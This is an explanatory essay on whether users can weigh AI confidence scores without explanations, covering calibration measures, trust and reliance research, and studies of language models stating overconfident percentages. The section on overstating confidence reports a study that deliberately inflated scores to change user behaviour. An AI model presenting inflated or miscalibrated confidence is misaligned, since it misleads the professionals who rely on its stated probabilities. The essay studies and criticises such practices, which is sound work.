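# Confidence scores in AI recommendations: whether users can weigh them without an explanation

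## What a confidence score says and what its user has to do with it

Many AI systems that advise professionals attach a confidence score to each recommendation. The score is the probability the system assigns to that recommendation being correct, given as a number or as a word such as "likely". A chest X-ray program may show a radiologist "pneumonia, 72%" beside the image, and a program that sorts network alerts may mark one as "malicious, 91%" for a security analyst. The professional still makes the final decision. Researchers disagree about whether a good score is enough for the professional to decide well, or whether the system must also explain its recommendation.

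A radiologist who sees "pneumonia, 72%" can accept the finding, change it (to an old scar, say) or reject it and report clear lungs. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give a general rule for this choice, which is to follow the AI when it is at least as likely as the user to be right about the case. If the program is right on 72 of 100 films like this one, the radiologist should follow it if she alone would be right on 60, but keep her own reading if she would be right on 85. To apply the rule, she has to know what the 72% refers to, whether it is accurate, and how good she is at reading films of this kind.

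### Where the number comes from

The confidence score usually comes from the classifier itself, the model that sorts each image into a class. A neural network with a softmax output computes one raw value per class, raises *e* to the power of each value and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the outputs add up to 1. Raw values of 2.0 for "pneumonia" and 1.06 for "no pneumonia" become 72% and 28%. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) defines confidence this way, as the model's predicted probability for the most likely outcome.

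Commercial products add their own steps, which change what the score means. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a chest X-ray program, computes a coarse map of the image, with a probability at each position for each kind of lesion. According to *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, it reports the highest value on the map as a score between 0 and 100. A score of 72 therefore describes only the most suspicious spot on the film, so in principle a small patch and a whole white lobe could both produce it. In *Using AI to exclude pathology on xrays*, from the Radiological Society of North America, the vendor rescaled 85 separate predictions and used the highest as the overall "probability" that a film was abnormal. *Performance of artificial intelligence-based software for the automatic detection of lung lesions* notes that Fujifilm's CXR-AID gives one index for nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with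 fluid or pus) and collapsed lung, without classifying what it has marked. All these scores run from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, so a user could easily assume they mean the same thing.

Other systems use a separate estimator of how uncertain the model should be. One approach runs many versions of a model on the same case and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) builds on another approach, reconstruction. The prediction model compresses the patient's data into a few features, and an extra component reconstructs the original data from them. The uncertainty is the sum of |*x* − *x̂*| over all the inputs, where *x* is the original value and *x̂* is the reconstructed one. This assumes that both the predictor and the reconstruction component work well on patients who resemble the training data and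 badly on patients who do not. The assumption seems right for unusual patients, but it is less clear for a typical-looking patient whose disease looks just like another one, since such a case could be easy to reconstruct and still hard to diagnose. The result is also a distance, so someone has to convert it before it can be shown as a percentage.

There are more ways to get a confidence score from a language model, and less agreement on which to use. Li and Steyvers call confidence estimation for these models an open research area. A developer can read off the probability the model gave to each word of its answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. The model can also write "I am about 80% sure", but that sentence is generated text like the rest of the answer, and nothing in how the model produces it ensures that answers given with that figure are correct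 about 80% of the time.

### What the number leaves out

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the recommendations are correct, so that about 80% of those marked 80% are right. Raw outputs are often not calibrated. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* gives the example of a program that checks dogs for lymphoma and outputs 0.8. A vet may well read this as an 80% chance of lymphoma, but that reading is sound only after someone has compared the program's outputs with its actual accuracy and adjusted them. The article recommends showing the calibrated figure alongside the raw one.

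Calibration also describes a group of cases. If 100 films carry a calibrated 72%, about 28 of those recommendations are wrong, and the score doesn't show which ones. A program that was right 72% of the time and marked every film 72% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling films apart, an ability called discrimination. A score that matches the hit rate in one population may not match it in another. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested Lunit's program on children, though the company had trained it on 262,445 radiographs of adults.

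A confidence score also cannot reflect information the program never received. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* notes that Lunit's product does not consider earlier radiographs or side views. A radiologist who remembers the same shadow from last year's film therefore knows something that the 72% does not take into account.

Cut-offs also hide information about the score. The program in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* computes a separate score for each of eight findings and calls a finding positive above 50. Scores of 50 or less were not accessible, so a film scoring 49 and a film scoring 2 were both reported only as negative. At one Korean hospital, Lunit's program outlined any region scoring above 15%, so it could outline a region that was probably normal by its own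 score, such as one at 20%.

The score also does not measure how ill the patient is. *Development of a new prognostic model to predict pneumonia outcome*, the study from that hospital, describes the score as the probability that the film contains an abnormal lesion, and then uses it to stand for the severity of the pneumonia. The two may well be correlated, since large dense lesions are easier to detect, but a score that is well calibrated for the presence of a lesion need not track severity. The score also does not account for how much harm a mistake would do. Missing a pneumonia and prescribing needless antibiotics are different harms, and a 72% chance may justify treatment in one patient and another test in the next.

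### Trust and reliance

The terms for what users do with such advice come from research on autopilots and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two mistakes operators make. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. False alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often occur because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

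Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), open with cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Lee and See's most useful distinction is between trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach a goal in an uncertain situation where one could come to harm. Reliance is behaviour. A radiologist shows trust when she rates a program 6 out of 7 on a questionnaire, and reliance when she changes her report to match its output. Her reliance may not match her trust, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect what people do. At the Korean hospital,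 doctors reached the AI result by scrolling down from the original radiograph, so a doctor who thought highly of the program but never scrolled did not rely on it.

Overreliance means following a wrong AI recommendation, as when a radiologist reports pneumonia on a clear film because the program gave that diagnosis. Underreliance means rejecting a correct recommendation. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. Some overreliance is unavoidable. A user who follows every recommendation that has a calibrated confidence score of 95% will be wrong one time in twenty, and may still be doing the best anyone could with the information available.

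Automation bias, one cause of overreliance, is a tendency to accept automated advice while neglecting evidence against it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software, describes two kinds of error that can result. In an error of commission, the user acts on incorrect advice, as when a radiologist reports a pneumonia that she would have ruled out had she looked properly. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because no prompt came, as when she misses a broken rib that the program did not mark. Overreliance can also result from bad luck, when a user accepts advice with a well-founded confidence score of 95% and the advice turns out to be wrong. The user's final answers alone may not show whether the cause was automation bias or bad luck.

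A user's trust is calibrated when it corresponds exactly to what the system can do, an idea that *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) traces to work by Muir in 1987. Lee and See add that trust needs resolution and specificity. Resolution is poor when large differences in a system's ability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is high when trust follows a particular function, or changes from moment to moment as the system's ability changes.

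Zhang and colleagues applied this to single AI predictions. They point out that a high overall accuracy figure may raise trust without helping anyone tell which predictions deserve it. They want trust to vary case by case, and a confidence score for each prediction looks like the obvious way to achieve that.

Calibrated trust is a property of the user, unlike a calibrated score, which is a property of the system that a developer can check without involving users. A radiologist who accepts everything on the screen has badly calibrated trust even if every percentage is accurate. Conversely, a user can also have calibrated trust in a system whose score is not calibrated. If a program marks its findings 90% but is right on 70% of them, a radiologist can learn from experience to treat its 90% as 70%.

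### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is anything the system shows about why it gave this recommendation. Beside "pneumonia, 72%" it could take several forms:

- A local explanation covers this one prediction. The program highlights a region at the base of the right lung or, for a model that works from patient records, lists how much each item (fever, age, white cell count) pushed the result up or down.
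- A global explanation describes the model's general logic, for instance that it relies mostly on dense areas in the lower lungs.
- A counterfactual explanation gives the change that would alter the output: without the shadow at the right base, the result would be "no pneumonia".
- An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, such as three earlier films with the same kind of shadow and their confirmed diagnoses.
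- A written explanation gives reasons in sentences, sometimes with citations to a guideline or to the patient's notes.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) counts the confidence score as a kind of explanation. There is some sense in that, but it is better to keep the two separate, because otherwise one can't ask whether an explanation adds anything to a score.

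### Is the score enough?

Lee and See advise designers to show a system's past performance and its process, the latter by revealing intermediate results that operators can follow. They saw no conflict between the two, but research on AI advice has since tended to treat them separately. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) describes this division in medicine, where some researchers work on calibrating the confidence of language models while others design explanations.

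The argument for showing the score alone comes from decision theory. The radiologist needs to know how likely the program is to be right on this film, and a good score gives that probability directly. Li and Steyvers work out the accuracy that a person and an AI can reach together. In the simplest version of their model, it depends only on how accurate the person is, how accurate the AI is, and how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, with no term for the AI's reasons. A hospital can also audit a score by comparing a year of percentages with the actual outcomes, which is much harder to do with highlighted regions or paragraphs of text.

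Explanations also have drawbacks. They take time, and Rosenbacke's review describes clinicians who skipped them or used them only to confirm a first impression. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on security analysts, warns that users may trust a model too much because it seems interpretable. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that planners' eyes moved to the explanation and away from the shift plan they were supposed to be checking.

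All of this assumes that the user can apply the rule. In Li and Steyvers's model, the person knows exactly how accurate she is, but real people often don't. The score also has to be accurate for the user's patients, and she has to accept it as stated.

The opposing view starts from the 28 wrong recommendations among the 100 films marked 72%. Suppose the radiologist recognises a scar at the right base from last year's film. With only a number, she cannot tell whether the scar produced the 72% or the program picked up something she has missed. If the program also highlights the region behind its score and that region is the scar, she has good grounds to discount the finding. If the region is somewhere else, she should look there. The explanation lets her combine what she knows with what the program found, which she cannot do with the percentage alone. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making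 with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians who used a system called AICare similarly said their trust could grow when they could confirm that the features it weighted fitted the known mechanisms of the disease.

Zhang and colleagues give a different argument for local explanations. When a model is unsure, perhaps no single feature stands out, and the muddled explanation makes the user cautious. This seems to me a weaker argument than the scar example, because a muddled explanation would only repeat what a low score already shows. In the scar example, the highlight adds information that the score lacks. But a highlight only shows where the program found its evidence, not whether that evidence is good, so the program can highlight a plausible shadow and still give a wrong answer.

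US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if, among other conditions, clinicians can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. The FDA interprets "basis" to include evidence of performance as well as reasons. It recommends a plain account of the method, the data and the validation results, along with patient-specific information such as missing inputs. It also says that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The pneumonia program would not qualify for the exemption anyway, because software that analyses medical images is still regulated as a device. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act is less specific. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the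 result, but it does not prescribe an explanation for each case.

Wang and colleagues take a middle position, keeping the score and explaining the uncertainty behind it. In their example, a model wrongly predicts lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, with an uncertainty of 0.916. Their method splits that figure among the inputs and assigns 0.48 of it to "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw the breakdown said that a yes or no was not enough and that one must know how much the man smokes. With only the 0.916, she would have known to be careful but not what to ask.

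Deciding between these views requires comparing people who see only a score with people who see the same score plus an explanation. If people with only the score follow the right recommendations and resist the wrong ones, and adding an explanation doesn't change this, the score is enough. If the explanation makes people accept advice whether it is right or wrong, it does harm. If the explanation helps people tell right from wrong among recommendations with the same score, where the score can't help them, that supports the demand for reasons.

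Explanations have helped users in some studies and not in others. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%, while confidence was a weak predictor of switching. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. Clinicians in the AICare study also grew more confident, with no significant gain in diagnostic accuracy, so higher trust or confidence alone doesn't show that explanations improve decisions. To support Wang and colleagues' position, explaining the uncertainty would have to lower people's confidence in wrong predictions and raise it in right ones, compared with showing the uncertainty score alone. They report that pattern in their own study with medical experts.

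## Checking that the score deserves any weight

The radiologist can apply the rule only if the program's score has good calibration and discrimination. A hospital can measure both on past cases with confirmed answers before any user sees the system.

### Calibration error and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An analyst sorts the cases into bins by score (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compares the mean score in each bin with the share of recommendations in it that were right:

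ECE = sum over bins of (cases in the bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

An ECE of 0.10 means the scores are off by 10 percentage points on average. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

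Suppose three models diagnose the same 100 patients, choosing among several diseases, and each gets 75 right.

| Model | Scores | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% on all 100 patients (75 right) | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 95% on 60 patients (57 right), 45% on 40 (18 right) | 0 | 0.82 |
| C | 99% on the same 60 patients, 80% on the same 40 | 0.164 | 0.82 |

Model A gives every diagnosis a score of 75%, and 75% of them are right, so it has no calibration error. But identical scores don't help a doctor choose which diagnoses to check. Model B has no calibration error either, since 57 of the 60 diagnoses it scores at 95% are right, as are 18 of the 40 it scores at 45%. Model C ranks the patients in the same order as B, but its scores for the two groups are too high, at 99% and 80%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.99| + 0.4 × |0.45 − 0.80| = 0.024 + 0.14 = 0.164.

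Suppose a doctor working alone would be right on 60% of the patients in either group. With Model A, she should always follow the advice, and she gets 75 patients right. With Model B, she follows the advice on the 60 patients marked 95% and uses her own judgement on the other 40, which gives 57 + 24 = 81. If she believes Model C's scores, she follows all its advice, because even 80% is higher than her own 60%, and she gets 75 right. But if someone relabels C's 99% as 95% and its 80% as 45%, it becomes as good as B. Nobody can do this for Model A, because all its cases carry the same label.

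Developers call this relabelling recalibration. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reviews the common methods, including Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Both use cases with known outcomes to learn a curve that turns old scores into new ones. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression can fit any curve that never slopes downwards. In the paper's tests, isotonic regression cut the ECE of a rain-forecasting network from 0.089 to 0.008 and that of a loan-default network from 0.064 to 0.006, with little change in accuracy. Discrimination is harder to repair because, according to Li and Steyvers, improving it typically requires changes to the model's design or training.

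One weakness of ECE is that it depends on how many bins the analyst chooses, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, warns that ECE can also be inadequate for severely overconfident models. If nearly every score is above 90%, the result depends on only one or two bins. The paper therefore adds a version of ECE in which each bin holds the same number of cases.

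The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination. Models A, B and C get 0.188, 0.128 and 0.177, so C does slightly better than A, although C's ECE is much worse. A Brier score alone can't show whether a model is poor at calibration or discrimination, so it is worth asking for ECE and AUROC as well.

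### Why discrimination can matter more than accuracy

A buyer who compares systems by accuracy alone may pick the worse adviser. Li and Steyvers derive when this happens. In their model, a person has a hit rate of *c*, the AI has an accuracy of *θ*, and *d* is the distance between the AI's typical scores on right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. If she applies the rule perfectly, her accuracy becomes

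*c* × [*θ*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *θ*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *θ* × [1 − Φ(*r*)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *r* = (logit *c* − logit *θ*)/*d* − *d*/2. Φ(*r*) is the share of the AI's right answers with scores too low for her to follow, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the same share for its wrong answers. The first bracket is therefore the share of cases in which she keeps her own answer. The last term is the share in which she follows the AI and it is right. As *d* grows, more of the wrong answers get scores low enough for her to reject them.

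Someone who is right 55% of the time would reach 71% with help from an AI that has 66% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.76. She would reach 77% with an AI that is also right only 55% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.99.

Li and Steyvers then tested this on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and named the most common colour. Participants answered, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer. Unaided, they were right 55% of the time. Four of the five assistants were 66% accurate. Their AUROCs were 0.50, 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99, and their users' final answers were right 67%, 69%, 73% and 78% of the time, respectively. The fifth assistant was only 55% accurate but had an AUROC of 0.99, and its users also reached 78%.

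The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size in practice is less certain. An AUROC of 0.99 is well above any in the language model tests described below. Participants also saw the correct answer after each of the 100 trials, so they could learn how reliable the scores were. A radiologist, by contrast, may wait weeks to find out whether a shadow was pneumonia, or may never find out.

### Scores that mislead on individual cases

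*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when a confident recommendation is wrong. The researchers gave 184 adults from the general public 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles. On eight puzzles, which the researchers call calibrated, the AI showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven, which they call miscalibrated, it showed high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The other five had medium confidence.

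Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 on the miscalibrated ones. The researchers also computed two ratios. For automation bias, they took people who began with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, and divided how often they ended up wrong by how often they stayed right. The ratio was 0.14 for calibrated advice and 0.46 for miscalibrated advice. Both are below 1, so most people resisted wrong advice even when it was labelled high-confidence. For conservatism bias, they took people who began with a wrong answer and then saw right advice, and divided how often they stayed wrong by how often they corrected themselves. This ratio was 0.54 for calibrated advice and 6.29 for miscalibrated advice. People mostly ignored right advice when it had a low-confidence label, so underreliance was the bigger problem in this study.

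However, the comparison of 20 points with 2 doesn't measure the effect of calibration as most researchers define it. Calibration describes groups of cases, so a single answer can't be miscalibrated. Model B above has an ECE of 0, yet 21 of its 100 diagnoses would count as miscalibrated by the study's definition: the 3 wrong ones marked 95% and the 18 right ones marked 45%. Fregosi and colleagues varied whether the label separated right advice from wrong, which is closer to discrimination. Their automation-bias figures for "miscalibrated" and "high confidence" advice are identical because both cover the same cases, wrong answers with a high label.

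The study is still evidence that people rely on the label. Participants followed high-confidence advice and discounted low-confidence advice, and did well or badly depending on whether the labels matched how good the advice was. They couldn't have learned to do better, because the labels were right on eight puzzles and misleading on seven. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 to 1.87 on a four-point scale), while their ratings of calibrated and miscalibrated advice differed much less (2.21 to 2.09). Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the puzzles, because each condition used different ones and everyone solved them in the same order.

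### Whether users notice a biased score

A cleaner test of calibration keeps the AI's accuracy fixed and varies only its confidence scores. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this by asking 126 people to tell apart photos of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. The AI was right on 70% of the photos, and its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People working alone were right on about 65%.

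Calibrated scores raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. Scores that were 10 points too high raised it by only 7.2, because people followed more wrong advice, and scores that were 10 points too low raised it by only 6.5, because people rejected more good advice. Most participants thought the scores were about right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised it as underconfident.

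In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants at the start whether the scores were too high or too low, and gave them feedback on ten practice photos. About three quarters now recognised the bias, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. People with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice. They also came to doubt the AI's accuracy, which had not changed. To use the warning well, they would have had to subtract 10 points from each score and otherwise treat the advice as before. Longer training may teach users to do that, but it is easier to correct the score before showing it.

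Users who find out that confidence scores are unreliable can lose trust for a long time. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI's answer to each of 60 questions was right, then showed them whether it was. For some players, the AI got questions 11 to 15 wrong with scores of at least 70%, while its scores on the rest were calibrated. After those five questions, these players bet about 5 cents on average, against 7 cents in a group that saw only calibrated scores. They also judged correctly whether the AI was right 78% of the time, against 89% in the other group. Right answers with low scores reduced trust less. In a variant with two kinds of question, confidently wrong answers on one topic, such as mathematics, also lowered bets on the other.

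The loss was clear after three or more bad answers, and after one it was too small to distinguish from chance. Players got better at judging the AI again towards the end of the game, but they kept betting less. The game took under seven minutes and only cents were at stake, so it doesn't show how long five bad recommendations would affect a clinic's trust in an AI. Still, the result reveals a harm that ECE doesn't measure, because ECE counts a score that is 20 points too high the same as one that is 20 points too low.

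Nizri and colleagues were more sceptical about calibration. Their participants saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, or saw loan repayment predictions and rated how likely they would be to approve the loan. Recalibrating the scores did not change participants' trust in the model, and it did not notably change how closely their actions followed the scores.

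What did change their actions was a further correction taken from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks. It holds that people treat a stated probability *p* as if it were

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / (*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*)

At *γ* = 0.71, the value the researchers used, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The correction reverses this by showing a true 79% as 90%. People's actions then followed the scores more closely.

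This is weaker evidence against calibration than it may seem. The researchers measured the correlation between scores and actions, which shows only whether the two rise and fall together. If every rain forecast were 10 points too high, people could cancel too many picnics and the correlation would stay the same. The original scores were also off by only 6 to 9 points on average, so recalibration could change little.

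### Overstating confidence on purpose

If people make too little use of good advice, an inflated score might help them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. They first recorded how people used roughly calibrated advice that was right about 80% of the time. People changed their response in only about half the cases. The researchers then trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to find how to adjust the scores to make people's final answers most accurate. The best adjustment was to raise them, so that even a weak recommendation looked fairly confident.

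New participants then saw either the original scores or the inflated ones. Accuracy improved more with the inflated scores on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks in the UK, the advantage was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

This seems to contradict the city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues, in which inflated scores did harm. The likely reason for the difference is the size of the gap in accuracy between the AI and its users. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%, so almost anything that led people to follow the advice more often helped. In the city-photo experiment, the figures were 70% and 65%, and following the AI more often added nearly as many errors as it removed.

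Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. They tested no experts, and they never told participants which answers were right, so participants couldn't tell when the AI was confidently wrong. People in the betting game could see these errors, and they lost trust in the AI. Because of this difference, Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between the two studies. Fregosi and colleagues add that inflated scores could increase automation bias where the stakes are high.

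Inflated scores are a further problem for professionals, since they help people who underuse advice but harm those who weigh it properly. Suppose a doctor would be right on 85% of cases like the one in front of her, and the AI on 75%. She should keep her own answer, but if the screen shows 90%, choosing whichever answer seems more likely to be right would lead her to give hers up.

### The stated confidence of language models

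Studies from 2026 mostly find that the percentages language models state with their answers are too high. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, put 1,373 medical examination questions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. It gave 93% of its answers a probability of 90% or more, and 86% of those were right. Only 41% of the answers it rated between 80% and 90% were right.

They compared it with Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that generates no text and only assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers. Its developer trained it to make those probabilities match how often the answers are right. On these questions Jev was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.063 against 0.146, but this didn't help decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a clinician. For both models, about 94% of the answers in the most confident half were right. Selecting that half uses only the order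 of the scores, and Jev's lower overall accuracy offset its somewhat better discrimination.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case of Model C from mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after checks, its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only 9, or 10%, and the ECE was 0.513. The AUROC was 0.714, though this is a rough figure because there were only nine successes. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, against 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use such scores to decide what to try first, but not to predict whether an attempt will succeed.

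Sometimes a higher confidence score doesn't even mean that an answer is more likely to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on one narrow task. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Confidence differed reliably between models, so a score mostly reflected which model had answered. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found similar differences in a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 were both right 97% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 98% and 89%, respectively. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro also averaged 98% confidence but was right 84% of the time.

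More accurate models aren't always better judges of their own answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished four-option questions. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, narrowly missed having the best Brier score. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

Part of the problem seems to be how models produce the percentage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models assigned more confidence to answers presented as their own than to answers presented as the user's, largely regardless of whether the answers were correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal activity, but it was almost unrelated to the signal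 behind the stated percentage. When the researchers adjusted the internal activity so that the percentage matched the accuracy signal, the calibration error fell considerably. A model whose stated score is unreliable may therefore still contain the information for a better one.

A model's confidence may also fail to drop when the information needed to answer is missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer to each of 500 medical questions with the option "insufficient information". They tested GPT-5 and four older or smaller models, whose confidence changed little, though some chose the new option far more readily than others. Newer models also have trouble with such questions. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho included 162 questions whose correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer", and GPT-6 Sol chose it for 8.6% of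 them. A calibration test made only of answerable questions would miss this weakness.

### New hospitals and subgroups

A score that is calibrated at one hospital can be wrong at the next, even if the program reads films equally well at both. Suppose "pneumonia, 72%" is accurate at a hospital where 30% of films show pneumonia. The evidence in such a film raises the odds from 30:70 to 72:28, a factor of six. At a clinic where only 10% of films show pneumonia, the same evidence raises the odds from 10:90 to 60:90, so the probability is 40%, but the screen still shows 72%.

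Pooled figures can also hide errors in subgroups. If a program's recommendations scored at 80% are right 90% of the time for men and 70% for women, and half of the patients are women, the score is calibrated overall but too low for men and too high for women.

Changing the kind of question can have a similar effect. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran both of their models, without changing them, on three sets of medical questions:

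| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination questions | Jev | 74.8% | 0.063 | 0.845 |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.801 |
| Research abstracts | Jev | 78.4% | 0.141 | 0.766 |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 78.2% | 0.141 | 0.732 |
| Difficult diagnoses | Jev | 59.8% | 0.105 | 0.645 |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.768 |

Jev was better calibrated than the other model on examination questions but worse calibrated on difficult diagnoses, where its scores were also much less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. A hospital that had tested Jev only on examination questions would have greatly overestimated how reliable its scores were for difficult diagnoses.

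Calibration can also fail when the input includes irrelevant documents. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, had six models answer questions from a folder of finance documents. When irrelevant documents were added to the folder, accuracy fell for all six models, by between 4 and 18 percentage points. Confidence scores calibrated on only the relevant documents would then be too high unless they fell by the same amount.

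These are all test sets, so they can't show how far a score would drift between two real hospitals. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of models for medical images, points out that a hospital has to choose a confidence threshold before it starts using the system, based on cases like those in its own records, but will then use the system on unfamiliar cases.

### Checks to run before showing a score

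1. Write down what the score is the probability of, and what will count as a correct recommendation. Nobody can check a score for "the most suspicious spot" against a diagnosis of pneumonia without settling this.
2. Run the system on local cases that played no part in its training, in the mix in which they normally arrive, and with confirmed answers. Small samples mislead. If 90 of 100 recommendations marked 90% are right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.
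3. For each band of scores, list the number of cases, the mean score and the share that were right. Compute the ECE, but read the list too, especially the top band.
4. Compute the AUROC for right against wrong recommendations. The AUROC in a product's brochure may instead describe how well the program separates sick patients from healthy ones, which is a different thing.
5. Count the confident errors. Tahermazandarani and colleagues use the share of all cases that are both wrong and above a chosen score. For Model B with a cut-off of 90%, it is 3%. A sensible cut-off is the score at which staff would stop checking.
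6. Repeat these measurements for each site, age group, sex, type of scanner and kind of case that has enough patients, and for cases with missing or unusable information.
7. If the order is good and the numbers are off, recalibrate on some of the local cases and test the result on the others. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, leave the score off the screen and give users the overall accuracy, which tells them just as much.
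8. Run the checks again whenever the developer updates the model or the mix of patients changes.

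## Working out how much weight to give the score

A radiologist whose program passes all these checks still has to combine its score with her own reading. Suppose 10% of the films at her hospital show pneumonia. She reads one and puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%, then sees that the program's figure is 60%. Both figures are calibrated. The right combined figure depends on something the score doesn't show, and it is usually not the average, 45%.

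### Combining two readings

The calculation is easier in odds. Before anyone looks at the film, the odds of pneumonia are 10:90. The program's 60% means odds of 60:40, so its evidence multiplies the odds by 13.5. Her 30% means odds of 30:70, so her evidence multiplies them by 3.86. Her reading is evidence for pneumonia even though 30% is less than half, because it is three times the usual rate.

Suppose the two readings are independent given the true state. This means that among patients with pneumonia, her reading is no help in predicting the program's, and the same holds among patients without it. Both factors then apply in full:

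posterior odds = AI odds × own odds ÷ prior odds = (60/40 × 30/70) ÷ (10/90) = 5.79

Without the division, the 10% base rate would count twice, because both readings already include it. Odds of 5.79 correspond to a probability of 85%, which is higher than either reading.

If she based her 30% entirely on a shadow that the program had also taken into account, her reading adds nothing, and the answer is 60%. In intermediate cases, the two readings share some of their evidence. If the shared part alone would multiply the odds by *k*, and the rest is independent, the posterior odds are 5.79 ÷ *k*, because 5.79 counts the shared part twice.

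| Evidence the two readings share | *k* | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 85% |
| Some | 2 | 74% |
| All of hers | 3.86 | 60% |
| All of the program's | 13.5 | 30% |

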